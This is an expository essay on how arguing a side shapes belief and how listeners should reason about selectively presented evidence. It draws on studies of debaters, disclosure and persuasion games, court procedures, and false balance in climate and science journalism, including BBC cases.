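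Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues (2016) tested the difference between producing and evaluating arguments more directly. Participants answered some reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they judged answers and arguments presented as somebody else's, one of which was actually their own. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so if it was wrong.

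The card puzzle suits group reasoning because once someone explains the answer, others can see that it is right. Few debate motions have answers that are so easy to recognise. Groups also do badly when each member holds a different part of the evidence. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) showed that such groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and miss the better choice that their combined information would reveal.

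Another objection is that listeners are biased too. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each group found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and both said their views had become stronger. Mercier and Sperber can reply that these people already had firm opinions and were not talking to anyone who disagreed. The tournament debaters did argue with an opponent, for an hour, and still disagreed along the lines they had been assigned. But they were trying to win, and Mercier and Sperber expect argument to work best when people want to solve a shared problem. The results fit their account of how people produce arguments, and suggest that the good listener they describe is often someone with no side to defend, like Mill's disinterested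 bystander.

Even if the theory correctly describes how people reason today, that would be limited evidence about what reasoning evolved to do. People also reason when they have no one to persuade, such as when they plan a journey or repair a machine.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan that everyone else prefers. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups in which a member sincerely disagreed with the majority to groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The researchers also varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion. Sincere dissent led the others to produce more and better solutions than any version of the role, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed what he or she was saying.

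In a related experiment that year, Nemeth's team found that hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for their original view. These listeners may have treated the objections as a performance and felt they had now considered the other side. A sincere dissenter is harder to dismiss because she risks the group's disapproval and might herself be persuaded. However, these were student groups, and producing more ideas is different from reaching a correct decision.

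A meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk (1990) was more favourable to the use of a devil's advocate. He pooled experiments in which decision-makers received an expert's plan alone, the plan with a critique of its assumptions, or the plan with a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Those who received the critique made better decisions than those who received only the plan. The rival plan had no such clear advantage. Both Schwenk's and Nemeth's results can be right, because Schwenk compared the devil's advocate with no dissent, while Nemeth compared it with genuine dissent. An organisation with no dissenters can still gain from appointing a devil's advocate.

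*Polarized speech* (2022), a press release about the tournament experiments, quotes Schwardmann as saying that avoiding self-persuasion may take "a more collaborative approach to arrive at the truth". Researchers who sincerely disagree about a finding can work together in an adversarial collaboration. They agree in advance on a test and write down what each expects. They often bring in a neutral colleague, and they publish the result together.

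In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez used this method to find out why they had reached different conclusions about whether people work harder towards goals they help to set. Edwin Locke mediated. They traced most of the difference to how the experimenters had assigned goals. Latham's team had explained the reasons for a goal, while Erez's had simply announced it.

A more recent case concerned whether happiness keeps rising with income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, and Matthew Killingsworth had found in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth or so of people, and kept rising with income for the rest. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this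 because their survey questions could not distinguish degrees of happiness among people who were already fairly happy.

Each project explained why both sides had found what they did, which a verdict for one side would not have done. But there have been few such projects, and researchers who volunteer to work with a critic are probably more open-minded than most. The method also works only for questions that data can settle.

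### Arguing both sides in turn

Defenders of switch-side debating expect it to protect students from becoming attached to one side. None of the self-persuasion experiments described here tests this directly. The tournament debaters received a new motion in every round, so they argued for some motions and against others but never argued both sides of the same one.

Some of the tournament evidence is encouraging. Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap in factual beliefs of about 4 points, compared with 10 among the less experienced. But their gap in confidence was no smaller. Experience also wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not explain the smaller gap in beliefs. People who are less prone to self-persuasion may be more likely to keep debating.

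Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) came closest to an experimental test in *Creating Convergence*. They used the motorcycle case again, with 98 business students, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Without the list, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $21,800 more than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the difference was about $4,700, and 4% failed to settle.

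The instructions also mentioned that people in a dispute tend to overlook the weaknesses in their own case, so some students may have guessed what the researchers wanted. But in an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had not reduced it, because they expected their opponents to be biased and thought themselves immune. The tournament judges, most of them experienced debaters, predicted that debaters' beliefs would shift, and overestimated the effect on factual beliefs. Knowing about self-persuasion seems to reduce it much less than having to write down the weaknesses in one's own case.

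A student preparing to argue the other side has to do something similar at greater length. If people are persuaded most by arguments they work out for themselves, as Janis and King's results suggest, building the opposing case might succeed where an hour of listening did not. But it might just move her to whichever side she argued last. Researchers could find out by assigning some debaters to argue the same side of a motion twice and others to argue each side once, in random order, and measuring everyone's beliefs after each round. They would need motions containing factual claims with known answers. If the right probability for a claim is 90% and a debater returns to 50% after arguing both sides, she may have lost her bias towards her first side, but her estimate is still 40 percentage points too low.

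## What a listener can learn from selected evidence

A listener who hears selective evidence has to allow for whatever the speaker left out. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with a lower lifetime cost, including fuel, than others. Even if the chart is accurate, the customer doesn't know which furnaces the salesman left off it, or whether a chart of repair bills would have favoured a different model.

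### The clever arguer

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI safety, imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs hint at which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for the box whose owner pays him more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign in favour of box B and leaves out the rest.

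His conclusion shows only who paid more. It is no evidence about where the diamond is, because he would have written the same thing wherever it was. A curious person who first listed all the signs, and then wrote that box B had an 85% chance of holding the diamond, would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

The blue stamp is still evidence even if a hired advocate points it out, but what a listener should conclude from it depends on how the advocate chose it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he had always planned to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If his rule was to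 report every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

A listener can learn from what an advocate leaves out. In a comment below the post, Yudkowsky says that confidence in box B should start at 50%, rise as the arguer keeps producing signs, and drop sharply when he says "therefore", because that shows he has no more signs to offer. Another commenter adds that weak arguments can lower confidence even earlier, because people usually begin with their best. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* similarly uses a statistical model to show that a mildly favourable argument from a selective source can lower a listener's belief, because it suggests that the source had nothing better.

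Anyone can abuse this reasoning to dismiss an unwelcome argument by saying that the speaker selected it. Yudkowsky replies that people who care enough to be annoyed by an argument usually already know the best evidence for their own side. They therefore learn nothing new from what the opponent omits, and they still have to account for the blue stamp.

### Twenty items and one advocate

Suppose a town's new bus lane has made journeys faster, but people disagree about whether it has. There are twenty independent items of evidence, such as timings from different routes, and 17 point to "yes" and three to "no". Each item is twice as likely to point to the truth as away from it, like the flips of Yudkowsky's coin. A listener who starts at 50% and sees all twenty should end up with odds of more than 16,000 to 1 on "yes", because the 14 extra items each double the odds. Real evidence is seldom so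 independent, so the comparisons between cases matter more than the exact odds.

Suppose the listener hears only an advocate for "no", who shows him the three items that favour her side. If he takes them at face value, the odds are 8 to 1 on "no", and he is 89% sure of a false answer. But if he knows that there are twenty items, that the advocate has seen them all, and that she would have shown any that helped her, he can work out that the other 17 favour "yes". He then reaches odds of about 16,000 to 1 on "yes", the same as if he had seen all twenty.

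In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) proved a general version of this result. In their model, an interested party may withhold information but cannot lie about it. If the listener reasons well about the party's motives, and knows enough about what the party wants and what information is available, one such party may be enough to reveal all the relevant information.

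The unravelling argument starts with an advocate who has twenty favourable items. She will show all twenty, because hiding any would make her case look weaker than it is. If the listener sees fewer, he can therefore rule out twenty, so an advocate with nineteen would also gain nothing by holding any back. The same reasoning applies to eighteen, and so on down.

The listener has to know a lot for this to work. Suppose he thinks there are equally likely to be twenty items or four. Three items for "no" could then be most of a short record or a small part of a long one. If he works out the probabilities correctly, he will be about 74% confident in "no". He is wrong despite this, because he doesn't know how much the advocate could have shown him.

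The listener also has to be able to check what he hears. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on well-informed interested parties when the drawbacks of misreporting are large enough to deter it, but that in many situations they are small enough for people to accept. Being suspicious of what a parliamentary debater leaves out is little help when the debater makes up a statistic.

### Two advocates and a time limit

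If an advocate for "yes" joins the debate and both have unlimited time, she shows her 17 items and her opponent shows three. The listener only has to count them and needn't know how many exist or think about anyone's motives. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can make up for a listener's lack of knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but not in general.

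Yudkowsky says most legal systems depend on the same idea, since one side or the other has a motive to present any given fact. He thinks that with two boxes, two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer. He is less hopeful about questions with more than two possible answers. Suppose two drug companies are arguing about whose painkiller is better for back pain. Both have a reason to leave out a trial in which exercise worked as well as either drug.

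Time limits cause trouble even when there are only two answers. If each advocate may show only three of the twenty items, the listener may hear three for "yes" and three for "no". Reasoning about omissions no longer helps him. He can infer that each side has at least three items, but that would be true whether 17 of the twenty favoured "yes" or 17 favoured "no", so he should stay at 50%. If each item has a two-in-three chance of pointing to the truth, there is a 98% chance that both sides will have at least three items to show and the listener will be left in this position.

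The table compares two listeners. One only counts items, and the other also knows that there are twenty items and that both advocates have seen them all.

| What the listener hears | Listener who only counts | Listener who also considers omissions |
|---|---|---|
| "No" advocate alone: 3 items | 8 to 1 on "no" | 16,000 to 1 on "yes" |
| Both advocates, no limit: 17 and 3 | 16,000 to 1 on "yes" | 16,000 to 1 on "yes" |
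| Both, at most three each: 3 and 3 | Even | Even |
| Both, at most four each: 4 and 3 | 2 to 1 on "yes" | 16,000 to 1 on "yes" |

Allowing each advocate a fourth item helps the second listener a great deal because the "no" advocate has no fourth item to present. A limit therefore does the most harm when the weaker side has enough evidence to reach it. In practice, the "no" advocate would probably present a weak item or repeat herself, and the listener would have to notice this.

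The example also assumes that every item is equally strong. If strength varies, an advocate with 17 items can choose the strongest. Suppose each item has a random strength between 0 and 1. The best three of 17 would average about 0.89, while an advocate with only three would have to use them all, and they would average 0.5. A listener who can judge strength would then learn something from the debate, even though both sides present the same number of items. The "yes" advocate could also use one of her places for a summary of all twenty items, if the listener could check it.

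A limit on evidence can arise even if no one imposes it. Honryo's *Essays on Communication in Game Theory* analyses a sender who reveals favourable evidence one piece at a time. Presenting each piece is a burden to the sender, and each delay is a burden to the decision maker, so the sender has to choose when to give up and the decision maker has to choose when to stop listening.

Now suppose the "no" advocate is more skilled and makes each item seem twice as strong as it is, so that it multiplies the odds by four instead of two. With unlimited time, the listener still ends up at about 2,000 to 1 on "yes". If each advocate has time for only three items, the odds become 8 to 1 on "no". If the "yes" advocate had been the skilled one, the listener would have reached the right answer at 8 to 1, but only because of that advocate's skill.

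### Who goes looking for the evidence

In the bus lane example, both advocates already have all the evidence, but usually somebody has to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain how the way people are paid may lead two partisans to search harder than one neutral investigator.

Suppose a ministry can build a road, a railway or neither. It will build one only if it has good evidence for that project and none for the other, because evidence for both cancels out. Searching for evidence on either project takes effort and succeeds half the time. The ministry can't see how hard anyone searches, so it can base their pay only on its decision.

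The ministry could hire one investigator and pay him if it builds something. If he searches on the road alone, he has a 50% chance of producing evidence for exactly one project. If he searches on both projects, he has a 25% chance of finding evidence for both and a 25% chance of finding none, so the chance of evidence for exactly one is still 50%. The second search takes effort and earns him nothing, so he will skip it. The problem is worse if he can hide what he finds, because he can search on both and hide one result if both searches succeed. Paying him when the ministry builds nothing would reward him for not searching.

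The ministry could instead hire one advocate for the road and another for the railway, and pay each only if the ministry builds her project. The road advocate has no chance of being paid if she doesn't search. If both search, she has a 25% chance, which is the probability that she finds something and her rival doesn't. Both will search as long as the fee is more than four times the cost of a search.

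This argument is about effort, and it doesn't show that advocates will share evidence that hurts their side. It is also weaker if the ministry can pay directly for useful findings, regardless of its decision. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that reward the information itself, and concludes that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

### When more competition reveals more

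Advocates sometimes choose what to investigate before they know what they will find. For example, a company seeking a regulator's approval for its products might choose how to test them. Suppose 20 in every 100 products are safe, and the regulator approves any product with at least a 50% chance of being safe. The company can design a test that every safe product passes, along with a quarter of the unsafe ones. Forty products then pass, 20 safe and 20 unsafe, so each has a 50% chance of being safe. The regulator approves all 40, even though the company reports every result truthfully and the regulator knows exactly how the test works.

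A competitor that gains from every rejection would have a reason to test those 40 products again. If the competitor cast doubt on some of the safe ones, the company would have a reason to clear them. The only stable outcome is that the regulator learns which products are safe.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, analyse contests like this one with any number of advocates, whom they call senders. Their results depend on the fact that a sender can always add to what the listener learns from the others but can never take any of it away. They find that the set of possible outcomes never becomes less informative, and tends to become more so, when senders stop colluding, when more of them join, or when their interests diverge further.

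Adding a second advocate may achieve nothing if both prefer silence, because both will probably keep quiet. The theory also allows an outcome in which both reveal everything against their wishes, since neither can undo what the other has disclosed, but Gentzkow and Kamenica accept that this prediction is unappealing.

Even completely opposed interests don't guarantee full disclosure. If each advocate's reward rises in proportion to the listener's confidence in her side, neither can expect to gain from revealing more, and they may reveal nothing. This is because a listener who updates correctly cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower his confidence on average. The company and its competitor were different because their rewards changed abruptly when the regulator's confidence reached 50%.

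Competition can also change what the listener learns about. He might hear less about a product's safety and more about its price, which would leave him worse off if safety mattered more to his decision. Gentzkow and Kamenica can rule out a loss for the listener only when the information he gets with more competition and the information he gets with less are comparable, meaning that one contains everything useful in the other.

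Their results also require that investigating costs nothing, that every sender can run any test, and that the listener can absorb everything without effort. Under the last assumption, no advocate can hide an important fact among many trivial ones. A limit on speaking time, column inches or the length of an AI critic's comments removes the asymmetry, because an advocate who has reached the limit can no longer add what the listener is missing.

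### How people treat one-sided evidence

The theory requires listeners to treat silence as information. Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky (1996) tested whether people allow for an argument they haven't heard. Participants read the background to a legal dispute and then the arguments of the plaintiff's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or both. They then predicted how jurors who had heard both sides would decide. Those who read only one lawyer's arguments knew there was another lawyer and could have worked out much of the missing argument from the background.

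They still leaned towards the side they had read. They were also more confident than participants who had read both sides, though generally less accurate. People feel surer of a consistent story, and one side's arguments often make a more consistent story than both sides' arguments together. Asking people to rate the strength of the missing side reduced the bias but did not remove it. Listing the weaknesses in their own case had helped the business students who negotiated over the motorcycle accident in much the same way.

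Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the unravelling argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the guesser, guessed the number. The guesser earned more for accuracy, and the sender earned more for a high guess. In theory, a sender with a 5 will reveal it, so a sender with a 4 will too, and so on down, until the guesser should conclude from silence that the number is 1.

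In practice, senders revealed high numbers and kept quiet about low ones. Guessers realised that silence meant a low number, but not how low, and on average they guessed too high. The senders who stayed silent had correctly expected this. Guessers improved when they learned the true number after each round, but few listeners outside a laboratory are corrected so promptly, and some, such as a person who buys the wrong furnace, may never find out they were wrong.

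This was about as easy a test as the theory could have, because guessers knew every possible number, knew that the sender had seen the right one, and knew what the sender wanted. People who are too trusting under those conditions will probably do worse with a salesman or a politician, when they don't know what evidence exists.

A study of American salad dressings suggests that shoppers make the same mistake. Alan Mathios (2000) found that makers of low-fat dressings had generally listed the fat content before the law required it, while many makers of fattier ones had not. After the law took effect, the fattiest dressings lost sales. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about bottles that didn't list fat, the new information should have made little difference. However, the labels may also have made people think about fat when they otherwise wouldn't have.

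### Adversarial and inquisitorial courts

Some legal systems leave each side to find and present its own evidence. Others, called inquisitorial systems, give a judge or another official more responsibility for investigating. Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker (1973) compared the two in an experiment with law students playing lawyers. The students chose how many facts about a case to buy. Some worked for one party, and others investigated for the court. The researchers varied how many of the available facts favoured each side.

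Lawyers who worked for a party searched harder mainly when the first facts they found were bad for their client. This partly supports Dewatripont and Tirole, since having a side to defend motivated people to keep looking when a neutral investigator would have stopped. But it also led to the weaker side being over-represented in the evidence that reached the court, which made the case look closer than it was.

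The same thing could happen with the bus lane. If the "no" advocate searches until she finds all three items on her side, while the "yes" advocate stops at six because she expects to win, a listener who counts them will put the odds at 8 to 1 in favor of "yes" instead of 16,000 to 1. He still gets the right answer, but is much less confident than the evidence justifies. Whether this is a fault depends on what the court is for. A criminal court may want an extra search on behalf of a defendant who looks guilty, because the first facts to turn up are sometimes misleading and a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Someone who only wants to know how the evidence splits between the two sides would do better to ask the neutral investigator.

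Michael Block and colleagues (2000) instead measured how often each procedure brought out a damaging fact that one party wanted to hide. The inquisitorial procedure uncovered the fact more often when only that party knew about it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some related information. An opponent has a motive to expose the fact but needs a clue to know what to ask.

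Both studies used simplified cases and people playing roles, and neither shows which kind of court is more accurate overall. But they suggest that two advocates expose hidden evidence best when each has some idea of what the other is hiding. Real courts try to give advocates that knowledge through disclosure rules. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the United States Supreme Court held that prosecutors must not withhold important evidence that favours the accused if the defence asks for it. The rule relies on prosecutors to recognise such evidence, but in Engel and Glöckner's experiment, students who imagined themselves as prosecution interns tended to play down evidence that conflicted with their side.

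## Equal time for unequal evidence in the news

A court can order one side to hand over evidence, but a news audience usually gets only what two guests can say in a few minutes. If the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one guest's view, giving both views equal standing creates false balance. This can happen even if every quotation is accurate, because the mistake is in the weight given to each view.

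### How accurate quotations mislead

In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on the question "Is climate change real?" It invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to argue with Philip Foster, a climate change denier. Read refused because he thought the science was settled, so the station found another guest and went ahead. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, a philosophy paper that opens with this case, argues that the format alone gave listeners two pieces of misleading evidence. Foster's invitation from a respected broadcaster suggested that his view was credible, and the decision to hold a debate suggested that the evidence didn't settle the question.

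These are reasonable inferences for someone who has no other information. In the paper's example, a person shows an unsigned painting to two art historians, who disagree about who painted it. If she has no reason to trust one more than the other, she should suspend judgement, and so should someone who reads about the disagreement in a newspaper. But if the article doesn't mention that one historian used a method that nearly all other art historians reject, the reader will have reasoned well and still be misled.

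If 97% of experts accept a claim and 3% reject it, two experts picked at random will disagree about 6% of the time. If experts are evenly split, two picked at random will disagree half the time, which is more than eight times as often. But a producer who looks for one guest from each side will find them in both cases, so their disagreement on air is no evidence of how experts are divided. A listener who forgets how the producer chose the guests will treat it as strong evidence of an even split. Short time slots make this worse because, as with the bus lane, each side may have just enough evidence to fill its share.

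### Why reporters use the format

Reporters present both sides partly to be fair. The Online News Association's *Balance and fairness* describes balance as an attempt to present all sides of a story, and fairness as not slanting it towards the conclusion the reporter prefers. Presenting both sides is also faster, because a reporter can quote each side in an afternoon, while finding out who is right may take weeks and require training the reporter doesn't have. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, many editors who handle climate stories are not specialists, and as the deadline approaches they prefer to be "better safe than sorry".

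Quoting both sides also protects the newsroom from charges of bias. PressThink's *When quoting both sides and leaving it there is the riskier call* argues that middle managers grew used to quoting both sides as a way to reduce risk, and that leaving it there is reckless when the evidence allows a judgement.

Lack of time and expertise can't explain every case. In the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals, which public documents contradicted. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* discusses a study by Hughes and colleagues, which found that the BBC's main television bulletin reported the claim alongside a rebuttal from the Labour leader, without saying which was right. The BBC's own fact-checkers had already concluded online that the claim was false. The researchers suspect that television editors were afraid of seeming biased.

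### How often newspapers do it

The best-known count is by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004). They randomly sampled 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, and coded how each relevant article treated the human contribution. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were warming the planet and the view that any warming was natural. Another 35% presented both but emphasised the human role. The rest split almost equally between articles that presented only the human role and articles that mainly doubted it.

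Some of that balance may have been justified when it was printed. The Society of Environmental Journalists points out that scientists did debate the extent of human-caused warming 30 or 40 years ago, which would include the start of the period the Boykoffs studied. The case against the newspapers is stronger for the later years, when the evidence had accumulated.

The pattern has since faded in the press. In a follow-up, Maxwell Boykoff found that by 2005 American newspaper coverage no longer diverged significantly from the scientific consensus. Michael Brüggemann and Sven Engesser (2017) examined articles from 2011 and 2012 in leading outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and surveyed journalists who wrote them. The articles still quoted people who rejected climate science, but usually to dismiss them. Brüggemann and Engesser complain that this story of warners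 against deniers took attention away from more useful arguments about what to do.

A larger and later count by Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) covered 4,856 articles from 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019. About 90% represented human-caused climate change accurately, and accuracy improved over time, though several conservative papers did worse than the rest. The 53% figure is therefore badly out of date as a description of newspapers. But these counts cover only newspaper articles about climate change, so they don't show how often broadcasters stage debates like the one in Cambridgeshire, or how often journalists do the same with other questions.

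### What a second voice does to the audience

Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and colleagues gave people newspaper articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Compared with people who read only the expert view, those who read claims for and against the link thought experts were less certain and disagreed more. Other early results were mixed. In one study of two scientific controversies, reading opposing views made people less certain about one and more certain about the other.

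None of these readers had any other information about what experts thought. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether quotations still distort people's impressions when those people can also see the full count of expert opinion. He analysed answers from 393 Americans, each of whom read one statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars; 93% of the economists agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. They were far more divided on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing, 27% uncertain and 36% disagreeing.

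Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. Everyone then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two of its members picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 more economists would accept the statement. The chance of a shared opinion, calculated from the percentages, is about 87% for the carbon tax and 35% for the minimum wage.

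When Koehler combined the three answers, people who had read the comments distinguished less sharply between lopsided and divided questions, mainly because they saw less agreement on the lopsided ones. They were also less inclined to think that economists agreed enough on those questions to guide government policy. But the difference in the most concrete answer, the prediction about 20 more economists, could have been due to chance. Readers may have remembered the numbers fairly well and still formed a weaker impression of agreement.

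Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. People saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten unnamed films and guessed its overall score out of 100. In the first experiment, people who saw only the counts gave average scores of 90.0 to films that critics agreed were good and 54.6 to those that divided critics. People who also read the most positive and most negative reviews gave 88.4 and 54.1, so the gap shrank by only about one point. It shrank by four or five points in the third experiment, where people had to rate each excerpt before guessing. In that experiment, people who read the conflicting reviews also thought that critics agreed less in general, by more than a standard deviation.

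The effect on estimates is therefore small for people who have exact numbers, but their general impression can change a good deal. News audiences seldom get exact numbers. Koehler suggests that a filmed argument between two experts might distort impressions more than the written comments he used.

Koehler offers several explanations. People may fail to allow for how the evidence was selected, as in a 1980 experiment by Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett. Participants who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even when they knew he was unusual. Seeing one person on each side may also make readers think experts are evenly split, or the conflict itself may leave them unsure. Koehler's results don't show which of these matters most.

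Experiments on climate coverage have found similar effects. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, found that giving contrarians an equal voice lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, especially among supporters of free markets. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered these estimates even when a consensus view appeared beside them. It made no difference whether the contrarian had relevant expertise.

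An audience may also remember a claim after forgetting the reply. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports two experiments in which sceptical claims seemed truer to participants after a single repetition, although at least 90% of participants in each experiment accepted human-caused climate change. A news item that repeats a false claim to rebut it may therefore make the claim more familiar and believable.

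### Statements, warnings and extra guests

The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells the audience which view most of the evidence or most experts support. Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, recommended it in 2005. Reporters would still quote the dissenter but add that most specialists disagree.

Weight-of-evidence statements help counter false balance. In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, people who read one after the contrarian arguments did not lower their estimates of scientific agreement, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientists'. In Cook's study, a consensus message also cancelled the effect of false balance on perceived agreement. Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, concluded more modestly that the statements can remove some of the extra uncertainty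 that conflicting claims create.

Koehler's results are compatible with this, because a statement of the weight of evidence can help readers a lot without removing all the harm the quotations do. Koehler told all his participants the weight of evidence and tested whether adding quotations still did harm. The other researchers tested whether adding a statement helps people who have read the quotations.

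The order may matter too. Imundo and Rapp put the statement last. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes an experiment in which some of the 207 participants saw a consensus message and then misinformation, including a fabricated petition of dissenting scientists. The misinformation lowered their estimates of agreement again. But it attacked the consensus directly, which an ordinary contrarian guest may not do, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. In Koehler's study of economists, showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

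Correcting people's impression of expert opinion may not change their own views much. Rode et al. (2021) found that consensus messages raised perceived consensus but affected other attitudes less clearly, and *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports the same pattern. This matters less to a news organisation that aims to describe the evidence accurately than to campaigners who want to change minds.

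A broadcaster could also choose guests in proportion to expert opinion. The Nation's *The Distorting Reality of ‘False Balance’ in the Media* describes the comedian John Oliver's "statistically representative" climate debate, with 97 scientists against three deniers. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested a smaller version on 887 German students. The students read about an invented disease and its recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion in which an opponent of the vaccine attacked its safety and the health authorities. The panel had either three guests on each side or five scientists and one denier. In some versions a scientist replied to the denier, and in others the scientists stayed silent. In the second and third experiments, some students first read a general warning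 about false balance.

The table shows how much of the variation in opinion change each measure accounted for, after setting aside variation due to the other measures. Each cell gives the figure from the second experiment, then the figure from the third.

| Opinion of the vaccine | Five scientists to one | Warning beforehand | A scientist replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitude | 0.1%, 0.5% | 1.9%, 0.3% | 5.9%, 11.6% |
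| Intention to get it | under 0.1%, 0.6% | 3.7%, 1.8% | 7.8%, 12.9% |
| Confidence in it | 0.4%, 0.2% | 2.7%, 2.2% | 10.8%, 15.4% |

All the figures for extra scientists could be due to chance, and so could the 0.3% for the warning. In the first experiment, which had only 101 students, extra scientists seemed to help if one of them replied, but the larger experiments did not confirm this. Most students could recall how many guests were on each side, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. But only one guest spoke for each side in the first two experiments, and in the third the five scientists split up the arguments that one scientist had made before, so more scientists with more evidence might have done better.

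The warning helped whether or not a scientist replied, but a reply had a larger effect on every measure. Schmid and Betsch had already found, across six experiments in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019), that leaving a denier unanswered does harm. This complicates Read's decision to stay away from the Cambridgeshire debate. A refusal may persuade a broadcaster to drop the item, but if it goes ahead with nobody competent to reply, the audience could end up worse informed.

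Schmid and colleagues tested the warning only on questions where the evidence was lopsided. A warning should not change how people see a real controversy, but this one might make them suspicious of every two-sided discussion. Researchers could test for this with Koehler's design, which compares questions where the evidence is lopsided with questions where it is divided.

### The BBC's attempts to fix it

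The BBC had been working on this problem for seven years by the time of the Cambridgeshire debate. In 2011 its governing body, the BBC Trust, published a review by the geneticist Steve Jones of the BBC's science coverage. He thought most of the coverage was good, but found that the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality rules too rigidly and gave fringe opinions too much attention. To illustrate the problem, he imagined a debate between a mathematician who says that two and two make four and a campaigner who insists on five, with a presenter who concludes that the answer is something like 4.5 but the debate goes on.

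The BBC responded with workshops for its staff, and PressThink cites a newspaper report that 200 senior managers had to retrain. In 2014 the Trust adopted a policy much like Dunwoody's. In a passage that Koehler quotes, the Trust stressed "attempting to establish where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and making this clear to audiences.

Programmes did not always follow the policy. *False balance* (Nerlich, 2017) describes the reaction when Radio 4's Today programme interviewed Lord Lawson about climate change in 2014 and again in 2017. Lawson headed a foundation that contests mainstream climate science, and the second interview was apparently meant to offset one with Al Gore about his new climate film. Lawson claimed in the second interview that global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade. The broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, ruled in 2018 that the BBC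 had broken its accuracy rules because the presenter had not challenged Lawson enough.

That September the BBC's head of news told staff in a memo that they got climate coverage wrong too often, and that impartiality did not require them to include outright deniers. According to The NESS (2018), a sceptics' website, the memo also said that journalists should know a guest's viewpoint and how to challenge it effectively. Challenging a guest is the hardest part to do live. A writer can say where most experts stand in one sentence, but a presenter has to say it to a guest who will deny it, and may then have to answer a statistic she has never heard.

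A few notorious interviews show that a sound policy can fail when producers still think of two opposing guests as the safe choice, but they can't show how often the BBC gets this wrong or whether the workshops made mistakes rarer. In 2022 David Jordan, the BBC's director of editorial policy, said that everyone should expect the BBC to represent their views appropriately, even if they believe the Earth is flat. Critics mocked this, but "appropriately" could mean airing such views very rarely and with a firm reply.

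### When equal time is right

Someone has to decide which questions are settled. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *How should the BBC deal with competing evidence?* responds to a proposal that the BBC should be braver in guiding audiences through rival claims. The proposal gave three examples of claims that most qualified experts accepted: that human activity will continue to warm the planet, that an independent Scotland would have to raise taxes or cut spending, and that Britain's economy would grow faster inside the European Union. The think tank warns that the policy has profound implications for journalism.

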